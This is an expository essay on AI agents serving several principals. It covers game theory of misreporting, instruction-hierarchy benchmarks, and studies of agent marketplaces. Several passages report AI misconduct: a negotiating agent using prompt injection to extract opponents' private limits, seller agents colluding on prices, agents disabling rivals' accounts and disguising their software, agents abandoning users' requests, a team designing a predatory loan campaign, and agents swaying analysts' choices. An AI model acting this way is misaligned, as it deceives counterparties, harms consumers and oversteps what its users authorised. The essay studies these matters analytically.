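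In their example, a robot will divide a cake between two people, Ann and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. The cake will be either red or green. Neither person cares which, but Ann is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake evenly, each gets 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Ann when it is red and to Bob when it is green, they are in effect betting on the colour. Each is 90% sure of winning, and so expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

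No fixed weights can produce this policy. If Ann's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always splits the cake. If it is higher, Ann always gets the whole cake, and if it is lower, Bob does. A Pareto-optimal agent instead multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability that principal assigned to what the agent has since observed. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, Ann's is multiplied by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, so she has 90% of the total weight. Giving her the whole cake is then worth 0.9 × 30 = 27 in the weighted sum, compared with 20 for splitting it.

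The disagreement has to be large enough to change what the robot does. If Ann were only 60% sure of red and Bob only 60% sure of green, a red cake would raise Ann's share of the weight to 60%. Giving Ann the whole cake would then be worth 18 in the weighted sum, so the robot would still split it.

The agent also evaluates each action using the beliefs of the principal the action would benefit, updated on what the agent has seen. In a long task, small differences in prediction accumulate, and one principal can end up with nearly all the weight. Desai, Critch and Russell tested this in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), using a grid where each principal had a different goal square. One principal believed every move would work as intended, and the other believed each move had a 20% chance of failing.

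At first the agent headed for the goal of the principal who expected failures. After eight successful moves in a row, it turned toward the other principal's goal. The principal who expected failures had given eight straight successes a probability of only 0.8⁸, or 17%, so with equal starting weights the other principal would now have 86% of the total weight. In another run, the first move failed, and the principal who had considered failure impossible permanently lost all weight. Any principal who is completely certain of something risks losing all weight in the same way.

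Desai and colleagues also calculated that the losing principal expected much less from the rest of the task once the agent turned away from that principal's goal. They note that such a principal may want to end the cooperation. At the outset, both principals can expect to benefit from the arrangement only if neither can take back control later. Critch and Russell acknowledge that their model leaves out the fact that principals usually keep some control over their agents.

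The model also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs. If they don't, one of them can gain by pretending to be less sure. Suppose Ann still believes the cake is 90% likely to be red but claims the chance is 50%, while Bob reports honestly. If the cake is red, she has still predicted much better than Bob, so the robot gives her all of it. If it is green, her reported prediction is only moderately worse than his, so the robot splits the cake. Ann now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29. Bob expects 18 by his own beliefs, which is less than he would get from an even split.

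### Why principals exaggerate their wishes

Principals can misreport what they want as well as what they believe. In an assistance game, a robot serves a person but doesn't know at first what that person wants, and must learn it from their behaviour. With one principal, both sides gain if the robot learns the truth. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* why this changes with several principals.

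Suppose a robot sets a room's temperature to the average of what Ann and Bob each demonstrate, on a thermostat that runs from 10 to 30 degrees. Ann wants 20 degrees and Bob wants 24. If both are honest, the robot chooses 22. But Bob can get 24 by demonstrating 28. Ann then has a reason to demonstrate a temperature below 20, and they end up with Ann demonstrating 10 and Bob 30. The robot sets the room to 20 degrees, and has learned only that Bob prefers it warmer than Ann does.

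Fickinger and colleagues show that a widely used family of learning methods can be manipulated in much the same way, and that a computer can quickly calculate how. A better method cannot remove the problem entirely. Allan Gibbard proved in 1978 that, if principals can have any preferences, only a few kinds of method never reward misreporting: those that let one principal choose, those that restrict the choice to two outcomes, and those that pick at random between methods of these kinds.

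Suppose three principals vote on three options, with ties broken at random. Ann values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two principals vote for the second and third. If Ann votes for her favourite, the result is a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average. If she votes for the second option, it wins and she gets 0.4, so she does better by not voting for her favourite. Fickinger and colleagues propose discouraging false demonstrations by making them lower the principal's own payoff.

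Now suppose she votes by carrying out an option herself and enjoying the result, before the robot acts. If she votes honestly, she gets 0.5 from her own action and 0.33 from the robot's, or 0.83. If she votes for the second option, she gets 0.4 from each, or 0.80, so she is honest. Across all possible values for the three options, the share that can make misreporting worthwhile falls from 1/3 to 1/9. It falls to zero if the principals care enough about their own actions compared with the robot's. But that condition is hard to meet when a robot learns from one demonstration and then acts a thousand times.

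Fickinger and colleagues use Tay as an example of the problem. Microsoft released this chatbot on Twitter in 2016, and it learned from its users. Pranksters took less than 24 hours to teach it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences. That seems plausible for racist remarks, but the same consequences could discourage people from expressing honest wishes that their employers dislike.

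Honest demonstrations can also leave out the information the robot most needs. Suppose Ann values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and Bob values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total value, 0.8, but like C in the auction it is nobody's favourite, so neither would demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues propose a robot that lets people work in turn and rewards each person only for actions they have not chosen before, so that they gradually reveal their second and third choices.

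### Language models with conflicting instructions

Typing a request to a language model takes almost no effort, so users have less reason to be honest than if lying required a false demonstration. Developers instead tend to rank the principals and train models to obey the higher-ranking one when instructions conflict. Usually, the company that builds a product gives the model system instructions, which should take priority over the user's requests.

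Models differ in how well they follow even this two-level ranking. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave eight models conflicting system and user instructions on matters such as format and style. Some models favoured the system instruction, some favoured the user's, and for others it made no difference which channel an instruction came through. Within the Gemma-4 family, the channel had a stronger effect on larger models.

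Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, although its internal activity contained information about which side it would follow. The researchers raised its compliance with the system from 13% to 53% by adjusting that activity directly. They tried this on only one model and four conflicts, and conflicts over safety may work differently from conflicts over style.

*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) extends the ranking to any number of levels. Each instruction has a number, and the model is told to follow as many instructions as it can, choosing the one with the lower number if two conflict. The benchmark has 853 tasks with up to 12 levels, and about half are coding tasks. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the results for ten models. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 42.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 39.5%, although its reported score on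 ordinary two-level tests is above 99%.

The models could have handled most individual conflicts correctly and still earned these scores. If a task required 12 correct decisions and a model got each one right 93% of the time, it would complete only 42% of the tasks. But the models were also sensitive to how the ranks were written. Replacing simple ranks with scores that kept the same order lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points, which should not happen if a model is comparing only the order.

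In both tests, the conflicting instructions carry no information about who wants what from whom. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, come closer to an agent with several human principals. They tested 26 models in three situations:

- Employees of different rank give conflicting orders, and the model must decide which to accept. For example, a chief executive halts development of a new model while an engineer asks to continue it.
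- The model guards confidential information, such as salaries, and must answer authorised people without revealing anything to others. Some users falsely claim to have permission.
- The model arranges a meeting among people who reveal their availability only gradually.

Each user has a private session with the model, which receives every request and decides what to pass on. The agent therefore has more information about the conflict than any of its principals. Yang and colleagues found that models often failed to keep their priorities stable when users' aims conflicted, and revealed more private information as conversations went on. In the meeting task, they were slow to request missing information, or set a time before they had it.

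The difficulty may come partly from how models receive instructions. The systems that Yang and colleagues tested had no separate channels for different users, so the researchers put all the requests into one user message and labelled each with its sender. Models also learn mostly from conversations with a single user, which gives them little practice in keeping several people's wishes apart. Li and Shi (2026) test a different problem in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, where an agent must stay loyal to one principal while it talks to a counterparty.

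Yang and colleagues describe the agent's task as maximising a weighted sum of the users' payoffs within rules about rank and access. The weights are fixed in advance, as in Harsanyi's theorem. The tests measure whether models follow the stated rules, but not how well a model balances principals of equal rank who want different things, or whether it could settle a bet between them.

A strict ranking has the advantage over such balancing that nobody can gain by exaggerating a wish. The highest-ranking principal always gets its way, which is one of the methods that Gibbard's theorem allows. But principals then have a reason to misrepresent their rank, as the users with false permissions do. The ranking also helps only if the model applies it. Yang and colleagues suspect that models without a clear rule may favour whoever words a request most assertively. If so, every principal who cannot see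 the others' instructions would do well to make its own as forceful as possible.

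## Markets in which AI agents bargain for people

People who want to trade can each send their own agent instead of sharing one. A buyer's agent haggles with a seller's agent while other agents compete for the same goods. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has run two such markets with real goods. It tested its own models on its own employees, who know the technology well and had little at stake, so the results may not carry over to trade between strangers.

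### Swapping books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a market for books that employees in six offices wanted to give away. Each person chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read. An agent running on Claude then pitched and haggled with the other agents on an open trading floor to get its person a book they would enjoy. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, reports 201 participants.

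Each participant also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check what the agents had learned. An agent put about 27 of the 45 possible pairs (61%) in the same order as its person, compared with the 22 or 23 expected by chance. Anthropic calls 61% surprisingly good for such a short conversation, which seems fair, but it is a weak basis for trading.

Suppose Ann's and Bob's agents swap their books because each agent predicts that its person will prefer the other book. If each agent is right 61% of the time, and their errors are independent, both people gain in 37% of such swaps, both lose in 15%, and one gains while the other loses in the remaining 48%. If a swap is worth 1 to a person who prefers the new book and −1 to a person who prefers the old one, each person gains 0.22 on average, compared with 1 if the agents always predicted correctly. Real agents can probably do better by trading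 only when they predict a large difference between two books, since large differences should be easier to judge.

Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented. An agent choosing a book for someone on its own would have the same problem, so it doesn't come from the number of parties, the order of moves or unverifiable promises. Extra parties do make it worse, though. When three agents approve a three-way trade, all three people gain only 23% of the time.

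More text from each person might help. *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, by Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues, compares two ways of predicting what people like, using data from Amazon and the book site Goodreads. A language model that read item descriptions and a person's past reviews was competitive with a standard recommendation system trained on about a million interactions. The paper's measure differs from Anthropic's, so we can't use it to estimate how far the 61% would rise.

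Swapping goods can also require more lookahead than buying them. Suppose Ann likes Bob's book best, Bob likes Carol's best, Carol likes Ann's best, and each likes their own book second. No swap between two of them leaves both better off, so agents that accept only immediate improvements would never trade. But Bob could take Ann's book, which he likes least, and then trade it to Carol for hers, and everyone would have their favourite. He has to look two trades ahead and judge whether Carol will still want to swap. If his favourite is worth 2 to him, his own book 1 and Ann's 0, he should make the first trade only if he thinks the probability that Carol will make the second is above 1/2.

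Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and instructions, and found that the model made more difference than the instructions. According to Clubic, half the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half also had to help everyone leave with a book. The second group accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. Yet the ruthless agents scored only 0.02 points higher than the cooperative ones, while agents running on Opus scored 0.12 points higher than those running on Haiku, a smaller model.

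These scores use the ranking that Claude drew up for each person, so they measure how well an agent pursued what Claude believed its person wanted. People may have gained less from the better model than the scores suggest, because some of those beliefs were wrong.

### Better agents and better prices

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the company's first market, which used money. In December 2025, 69 employees in San Francisco, each with a $100 budget, let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Claude first interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. After that, the agents could not consult them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which an agent bought its user the same snowboard he already owned.

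The software gave the agents turns at random, and an agent could use its turn to list an item, make an offer or close a deal. On average, 68 other agents acted between two turns of the same agent, so a buyer who held out for a lower price risked losing the item to another buyer. If each of those 68 had a 1% chance of buying it, the item would still be available only about half the time. For the buyer, this is like a discount factor of about 0.5, even if the delay itself does no harm. The seller risks less from a refusal because other buyers may come along.

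Agents in the marketplace got their turns at random, just as a random draw picks the proposer in Baron and Ferejohn's legislature. Being picked is worth a great deal in the legislature, but in the marketplace a buyer who disliked one offer could look for another. Because everyone had the same chance of a turn, the turn order can't explain why some agents did consistently better than others.

The language model behind each agent can explain some of it. Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, and nobody knew which model they had.

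| Outcome | Estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher, but possibly due to chance |
| Price of an item that both models sold | $3.64 higher |
| Price when selling, across all four runs | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying, across all four runs | $2.45 lower |

These differences are large for a market where the median price was $12. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several buyers bid it up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

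Opus sellers received $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model on the price of the same item, so much of it may reflect which items the buyers chose. Anthropic notes that if Opus agents found better opportunities, even the estimates for the same item might overstate Opus's advantage.

In Rubinstein's game, both sides know each other's preferences, so the only skill that would matter is the ability to work out the equilibrium division. In Anthropic's market, neither agent could see the other's instructions. If a seller would take $30 and a buyer would pay $80, any price in between is possible, and each side gains by influencing what the other believes about its limit. These hidden limits are more likely to explain the price advantage than the number of agents or the order of their turns.

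Better models can also gain without bargaining, by choosing better trades. Dutchcowboys' *Claude speelt zelfstandig online game en leert zelfs zijn teamgenoten te verraden* describes an experiment in which Claude traded in a simulator that replayed old buy and sell orders from the online game EVE Online, so the original players could not react to its offers. Over nine two-week periods, Claude Fable 5 earned an average return of 43%, compared with about 4% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. Choosing better trades could help explain why Opus users in San Francisco completed more deals, but the two different prices for the bike must have come from haggling.

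### What people noticed

Participants in Project Deal rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. The sample is too small to show that nobody did, since at least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer Opus before the usual statistical test could rule out chance. These people could compare their results from all four runs, but an ordinary customer who sells a ruby for $35 has no way to see that another agent would have got $65.

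Instructions to bargain aggressively had no measurable effect on the chance of a sale or on what buyers paid. Sellers who gave these instructions got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from their higher asking prices. Participants chose their own instructions, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence on models, which were assigned at random. Anthropic acknowledges some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra, who found in 2025 that people's prompting strategies affect how well their agents perform.

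Schelling's work suggests one reason tough instructions might fail. His house buyer gained from his bet because the seller knew about it. If Ann secretly tells her agent to pay no more than $40, the seller's agent has no particular reason to believe the limit. The instruction lowers the price only if her agent can convince the seller that the limit is real. Otherwise, it may just prevent a deal.

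### Proving a limit and testing a claim

Anthropic is preparing norms for how its agents negotiate, according to a Financial Times report that Clubic summarises. One idea it has studied is a document, signed by the user, that sets out the agent's task and rules. The document may be meant only to define what the agent is allowed to do. But if it included a price limit that the other side could read, it would also work like the mandate that Schelling's board gave its agent.

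Two such documents could clash, like the oaths of Schelling's letter writers. If a lamp is worth $60 to Ann and $30 to Bob, but she signs a maximum of $40 and he signs a minimum of $50, the lamp stays unsold. Ann could also replace her document within a minute, whereas Schelling's board could not meet for months. Bob's agent would therefore know Ann's current limit, but not whether it would last.

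An agent may also reveal a limit it should have kept secret. Michelle Vaccaro analysed more than 180,000 negotiations between agents from a competition at MIT. One of the most effective agents used prompt injection, hiding instructions in its messages that made its opponents reveal private information. This works because a language model receives offers and instructions as the same kind of text. If Bob's agent reveals that he would accept $30, Ann's agent can offer just $31.

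Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tests how well Claude models detect a liar. One agent makes a series of decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lies at a fixed rate, and nobody warns the agent that any scout might be unreliable. Because the reports overlap, an honest scout will eventually contradict the liar. At higher rates of lying, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%.

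Extra parties make checking easier here, because agents can compare Bob's claim about a lamp with Carol's, while two agents haggling alone have no other report to consult. But more parties mean more possible liars. In another part of the EVE project, agents worked toward a shared goal until one received secret orders to sabotage the others. Dutchcowboys reports that their cooperation proved vulnerable.

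People may also find it hard to tell whether their own agent is loyal. Li and Shi test the risk that an agent fails its principal in talks with a counterparty, but an agent can also change what its principal wants. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* describes an Anthropic experiment, published in October 2026, in which 50 professional analysts worked with Claude on advice for a fictional farming cooperative. They made four choices between two defensible methods. A secret coin toss decided which method the agent would favour, and the agent was not allowed to mislead the analysts.

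The analysts chose the agent's method 86% of the time, compared with about 50% without its influence. When explaining their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned their source. Anthropic had deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences, and analysts who worked with AI were faster and made fewer serious errors. Still, the result makes a person's approval of a deal a poor test of the agent's loyalty, because the agent may have persuaded them to want it.

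### When many agents choose alike

A larger market should give buyers more choice, but only if their agents look at what it offers. Andreessen Horowitz's *Welcome to the B2A Economy* tested four consumer agents, including Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, in 11,307 runs. Muse usually began by retrieving up to 50 products from Meta's own catalogue. When it also searched the web with a browser, it opened only three product pages on average. Another seller has little effect on the price if the agent never sees its offer.

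When one of the four agents chose a product, there was a 73% chance that at least one other chose it too. More detailed requests changed their choices. Agents asked to pick between two hairdryers took the cheaper one in 91% of runs, but in only about half when the user mentioned fine or colour-treated hair. Andreessen Horowitz is an investment firm, and its partner in the tests sells to companies that want agents to choose their products, so both have an interest in showing that sellers can influence agents.

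Agents that represent sellers may avoid competing. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents sell a product that they all bought at the same wholesale price, with each agent trying to maximise its own profit. This is Bertrand competition, in which customers buy from the cheapest seller. If every seller charges $15 for a product they bought for $10, one can charge a penny less and take all the customers. In a single round, undercutting should push the price down almost to $10.

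Over many rounds, the threat of a price war can keep the price high. Suppose n sellers share a total profit of 1 per round, and any undercutting ends all profit from the next round on. A seller that undercuts gets 1 once, while one that keeps to the high price gets 1/n every round, worth 1/(n(1 − δ)) in total, where δ is the discount factor. The high price can last if δ is at least 1 − 1/n, so in theory larger groups of sellers must be more patient to collude. The threshold is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight.

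When Anthropic's agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin," and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by using a public board of listings.

Nobody could enforce these agreements, but sellers can easily see a price cut on a public board. The collusion therefore depends on what the sellers can check, much as shared readings help the responder in Wolitzky's repeated game. Hidden discounts would make the collusion harder to sustain. According to Clubic, the French competition authority has reported that companies it interviewed worry about similar collusion if agents come to negotiate prices with each other.

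The sellers were all Claude models, which may have made it easier for them to settle on the same price. But their similarity lowered everyone's reward in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as Ann and Bob's border game. Even though the agents could talk, they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same moment. Identical agents see equally far ahead, so none can gain as Ann did by attacking just before the others.

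In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. Each agent was trying to be first, and competition over turn order gets worse with many parties. Anthropic expects agents in real markets to behave less uniformly, because they will have different histories and often different makers.

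### Facts that only one agent knows

A group of agents can also fail because its members don't share useful information that only one of them has. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All four know the same three good things about the first candidate. The second has four good qualities, but each agent knows a different one. Each agent prefers the first candidate because it knows three good things about the first and only one about the second, although the second would win if they pooled what they knew.

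Anthropic gave groups of four agents decisions about hiring, investments and property, with the relevant facts divided among them. After a discussion, a majority of the group chose the better option in about 85% of cases with Mythos 5, but only 17% to 36% with the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. The groups failed because the facts were divided and the agents had to recognise which facts mattered. Broken promises and strategic lies were not the cause, since the agents had no conflicting interests.

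Larger groups may find it harder to use one member's knowledge. Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) summarises research from Emory and Stanford universities in which teams of agents did worse than their best member, even when they knew who the expert was. They tended to average the expert's view with everyone else's, and this did more harm as teams grew. If an expert correctly values a ring at $100 and the others say $60, the average is $80 in a team of two and $68 in a team of five.

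A team working for one client could lose track of the client's limits in the same way. Infobae also describes a study by Anthropic and the research programme MATS, in which agents that ignored ethics also ignored emails from agents that raised ethical concerns. In one task, a bank wanted higher margins on new loans. A single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it considered this predatory, while a team designed a campaign aimed at people in low-income areas. The gap between teams and single agents was much smaller with Opus 4.5 than with two older models.

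### Agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic also gave three copies of the same model access to one computer system and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. Only one rewrite could succeed, and at first no agent knew about the others. The agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised their own software as another agent's work.

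The agents' orders conflicted, and the agents made the conflict worse by misreading each other's motives. None could see who had instructed the others or why. Some eventually recognised that their rivals were also following orders, apologised in shared files, and agreed on a truce or asked for a human to decide. Agents running Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In some runs with Mythos models, one agent locked the others out and later restored their access.

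Several groups of Mythos 5 agents agreed to a performance contest between the three languages. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour it. It tried to gain by choosing the test, much as the proposer in a legislature gains by choosing the division. When it won, the other two ended the fighting by handing over the system and abandoning what their users had asked for, although the users had never agreed to be bound by the contest.

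## Programs that can read each other's code before they bargain

The agents with incompatible orders fought partly because none could see the others' instructions. Programs could in principle avoid this, because one program can read another's code before acting. The code commits a program to behave in a certain way, and anyone who can read it and be sure it will run can verify that commitment. This makes some deals possible that would otherwise fail. But the parties still have to choose among many possible deals, and they may have more reason to commit too early.

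### Keeping the peace with a copy

In a single turn of their border game, Ann and Bob would get 3 each if they kept the peace. But a lone attacker gets 4 and leaves the other with 0, so both attack and get 1 each.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each party submits a program instead of a move. The programs run on a shared computer, and each can read the other's code before it chooses. Suppose Ann's program chooses peace if Bob's code matches its own and attacks otherwise. If Bob submits the same program, both get a payoff of 3. If he submits anything else, Ann's program attacks and he gets at most 1. Neither gains by changing programs alone, so they can keep the peace even if they will never meet again. But two programs that always attack are also in equilibrium.

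Comparing the text of programs is fragile. If Ann writes hers in C++ and Bob writes the same program in Python, the two programs attack each other, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. A more tolerant program searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will keep the peace with it, and attacks if it finds none.

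When two such programs meet, each needs a proof about what the other will do. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows how both can find one despite the apparent circularity. Let S be the statement that both programs keep the peace. If S has a short enough proof, both programs will find it and keep the peace, so S will be true. According to the theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. The programs therefore keep the peace if they can search for long enough proofs. Nobody can exploit such a program, because it keeps the peace only after proving that the other will too.

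In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) pair this suspicious program with a trusting one, which keeps the peace unless it can prove that the other will attack. Swapping "peace" and "attack" turns each program into the other and every proof into another of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. The suspicious program never keeps the peace with an attacker, so it must be the one that attacks, and the trusting program gets 0.

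### Many possible deals

Tennenholtz's programs can support much more than peace in the border game. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow 2008) summarises the general result that any outcome the two parties can reach by randomising independently can be an equilibrium, as long as each gets at least the lowest payoff the other could force on it. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems.

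Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, extended the result to outcomes that need a joint lottery and to other conditional commitments, such as contracts and advertisements. They first had to deal with commitments that contradict each other. If two shops each promise to undercut the other's price by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. The paper therefore lets a commitment depend on the text of the other party's commitment, but not on the move that results from it.

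Their theorem covers any game with two parties and a finite number of moves. It assumes that both parties know the game and carry out their commitments, and that each commitment can depend on the exact text of the other. Either party can decline to commit and play the original game.

Suppose Ann and Bob want the same item. If one fights for it and the other gives way, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both fight, each gets 2, and if both give way, neither gets anything. When their programs randomise independently, the best equal outcome is 3.125 each, which requires each to fight with probability 0.625. A joint lottery can give each an expected 5. Each party submits a random number between 0 and 1, and the programs add the two numbers and keep the fractional part. If the result is below 1/2, Ann fights and Bob gives way, and otherwise they do the reverse. Neither can change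 the odds, because the result is random as long as one of the numbers is. If Bob proposes a different lottery, Ann's program fights, and he gets at most 2.

When two parties divide a pie, the theorem allows every division, as Nash's demand game does, because for any split a program can be written to accept only that split. The programs can read each other's code, but Ann and Bob have to write them first, each guessing what the other is writing.

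Kalai and colleagues compare this to a property office with many contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They think ordinary conversation would usually be enough to settle on a contract. But Ann and Bob may disagree about which contract to sign, even if both would rather sign one than none. The theorem extends to larger groups if the members can coordinate their punishments, but then all of them must settle on compatible commitments.

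### Programs that run each other

It may be impossible to prove how a large neural network will behave, so *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies programs that run each other's code to check what it does.

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a simple program for two parties. With a small probability ε, it keeps the peace immediately. Otherwise, it runs the other party's program against itself and copies the result. If Ann and Bob both submit this program with ε = 0.05, each starts a chain of simulations that averages 19 levels. The last program in the chain keeps the peace, and every program above copies it. If Bob instead submits a program that always attacks, he gets 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.15 on average, rather than 3.

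With three parties, each program would have to run two others, and each of those would run two more. Let f be the probability that the process eventually stops. Either the program stops at once, or both of its simulations have to stop:

f = ε + (1 − ε)f².

With three parties and ε below 1/2, the process stops with probability ε/(1 − ε), which is only 5.3% at ε = 0.05. The process is certain to stop only if each program starts no more than one simulation on average. This requires an ε of at least 1/2 with three parties and 8/9 with ten, but a program that keeps the peace unconditionally 89% of the time is easy to exploit.

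A program could instead pick one of the others at random and simulate only that one. This works in some games, but not if Ann has to punish whichever party was first to break an agreement. If she sees Bob attack in a simulation, he may have broken the agreement first or may be punishing Carol for doing so.

Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. The position of the first number below ε determines which round of an imaginary repeated game the programs are in. If Ann's program is in round 20, it simulates all the programs in rounds 1 to 19 by removing numbers from the start of the list they receive. Every simulation is in an earlier round, and programs in round 1 simulate nothing, so the process always stops. This history also shows Ann who attacked first. If the computer stores results instead of recomputing them, three parties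 need only about 57 simulations on average at ε = 0.05.

This restores the folk theorem for any number of parties, as long as each gets strictly more than the others could hold it to. The programs now look ahead by simulating a history of play. When ε is small, that history has many rounds, and gaining from cheating is as hard as it would be among patient parties who meet repeatedly.

Without shared random numbers, programs cannot reach some agreements. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, three pirates can split 30 gold pieces equally, getting 10 each. A pirate who cheats alone gets 14 and leaves the others nothing, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9.

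Suppose the first pirate's program cheats 75% of the time. The other two pirates' programs simulate it with their own random numbers, so each simulation shows cheating 75% of the time, independently of the other simulation and of what the first program actually does. Both pirates hire lawyers only 56% of the time, and the first pirate gets 10.75 pieces on average instead of 10. Cheating in return doesn't deter him either. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, programs that rely only on simulation cannot sustain the equal split in this game.

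### Racing to commit

So far, the parties have submitted their programs simultaneously. If Ann can publish hers first, she can use it to demand 0.9 of the pie and Bob will accept 0.1, as he would with any binding commitment he could see.

Bob would like to do the same to Ann. In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo called this problem the commitment race. If the first party to commit gains an advantage, each has a reason to commit before thinking carefully, and the commitments may be incompatible.

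Suppose the payoffs are those of Schelling's letter writers, and Ann can commit now or spend a week studying the problem. As in their case, she does better to commit now if the chance that Bob also commits now is below 0.4. If Bob might also commit during the week, she has even less reason to wait. Each party can reduce the risk of a clash by moving before the other is ready, but if both rush, neither will have any code to read.

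Larger groups are more likely to clash. If each party commits at once with probability 0.4, two parties clash 16% of the time and seven clash 84% of the time.

Learning more can also hurt a party in this race. Bob accepts 0.1 only because he has read Ann's program. If his program instead demanded half without reading hers, and Ann could see this, she would do better to ask for half, since demanding 0.9 would get her nothing. Like the follower in Bagwell's game, Bob may prefer not to see what the other party has done.

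A conditional commitment is less dangerous than a fixed demand. Bob could publish a program that splits the pie equally with anyone who accepts half and refuses anyone who asks for more. Ann would then have no reason to demand 0.9, as long as Bob published the program before she committed. But if Ann's own conditional program treats 0.6 as her fair share, the two programs will still fail to agree.

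Waiting avoids a clash and gives Ann time to find out what Bob considers fair, but she gets 0.3 instead of 0.5 if he commits in the meantime. Waiting is therefore a good choice only if she expects Bob to wait too, or thinks a clash is likely enough to justify the loss.

### Making a clash less costly

The parties could also agree beforehand to make a clash less harmful, without settling who should give way. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that leaves no party worse off, however the original game would have turned out. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for such changes using promises that others can check afterwards.

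In one example, melting ice opens a seaway between two countries, Ann and Bob. Each can claim the disputed part by announcement or by sending its navy. Each might prefer to take its chances in this contest, because a country that sends its navy gets a payoff of 5 if the other only makes an announcement. They agree instead to write "announcement" or "navy" on pieces of paper and turn them over at the same time. The agreement converts each original payoff v into 0.6v + 2.

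| Ann's choice | Bob's choice | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Announcement | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Navy | Announcement | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Announcement | Navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Navy | Navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

(Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 in the last row, but their conversion rule gives −4.)

The countries produce the new payoffs with lotteries over real actions. If both write "navy", a fair coin decides between war and joint control, for an average payoff of −4. In the other improvements, both countries claim the whole seaway, including the other's waters, which neither would normally do. If one claims it by navy and the other by announcement, the first gets 8 and the second gets −1, for a total of 7 instead of 5. When only Ann has written "navy", she gets the 8 with probability 2/3 and Bob with probability 1/3, so she averages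 5 and he averages 2.

The agreement is safe only if the countries write down the choices they would otherwise have made. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume this because the conversion changes the size of the payoffs but not how each country ranks its options or lotteries over them. For example, when both countries use the same equilibrium strategy, each chooses its navy with probability 3/13 in either version, and the conversion raises its expected payoff from 1.54 to 2.92. But a real government might be bolder if a clash meant only an even chance of war, and enough extra clashes could make both countries worse off.

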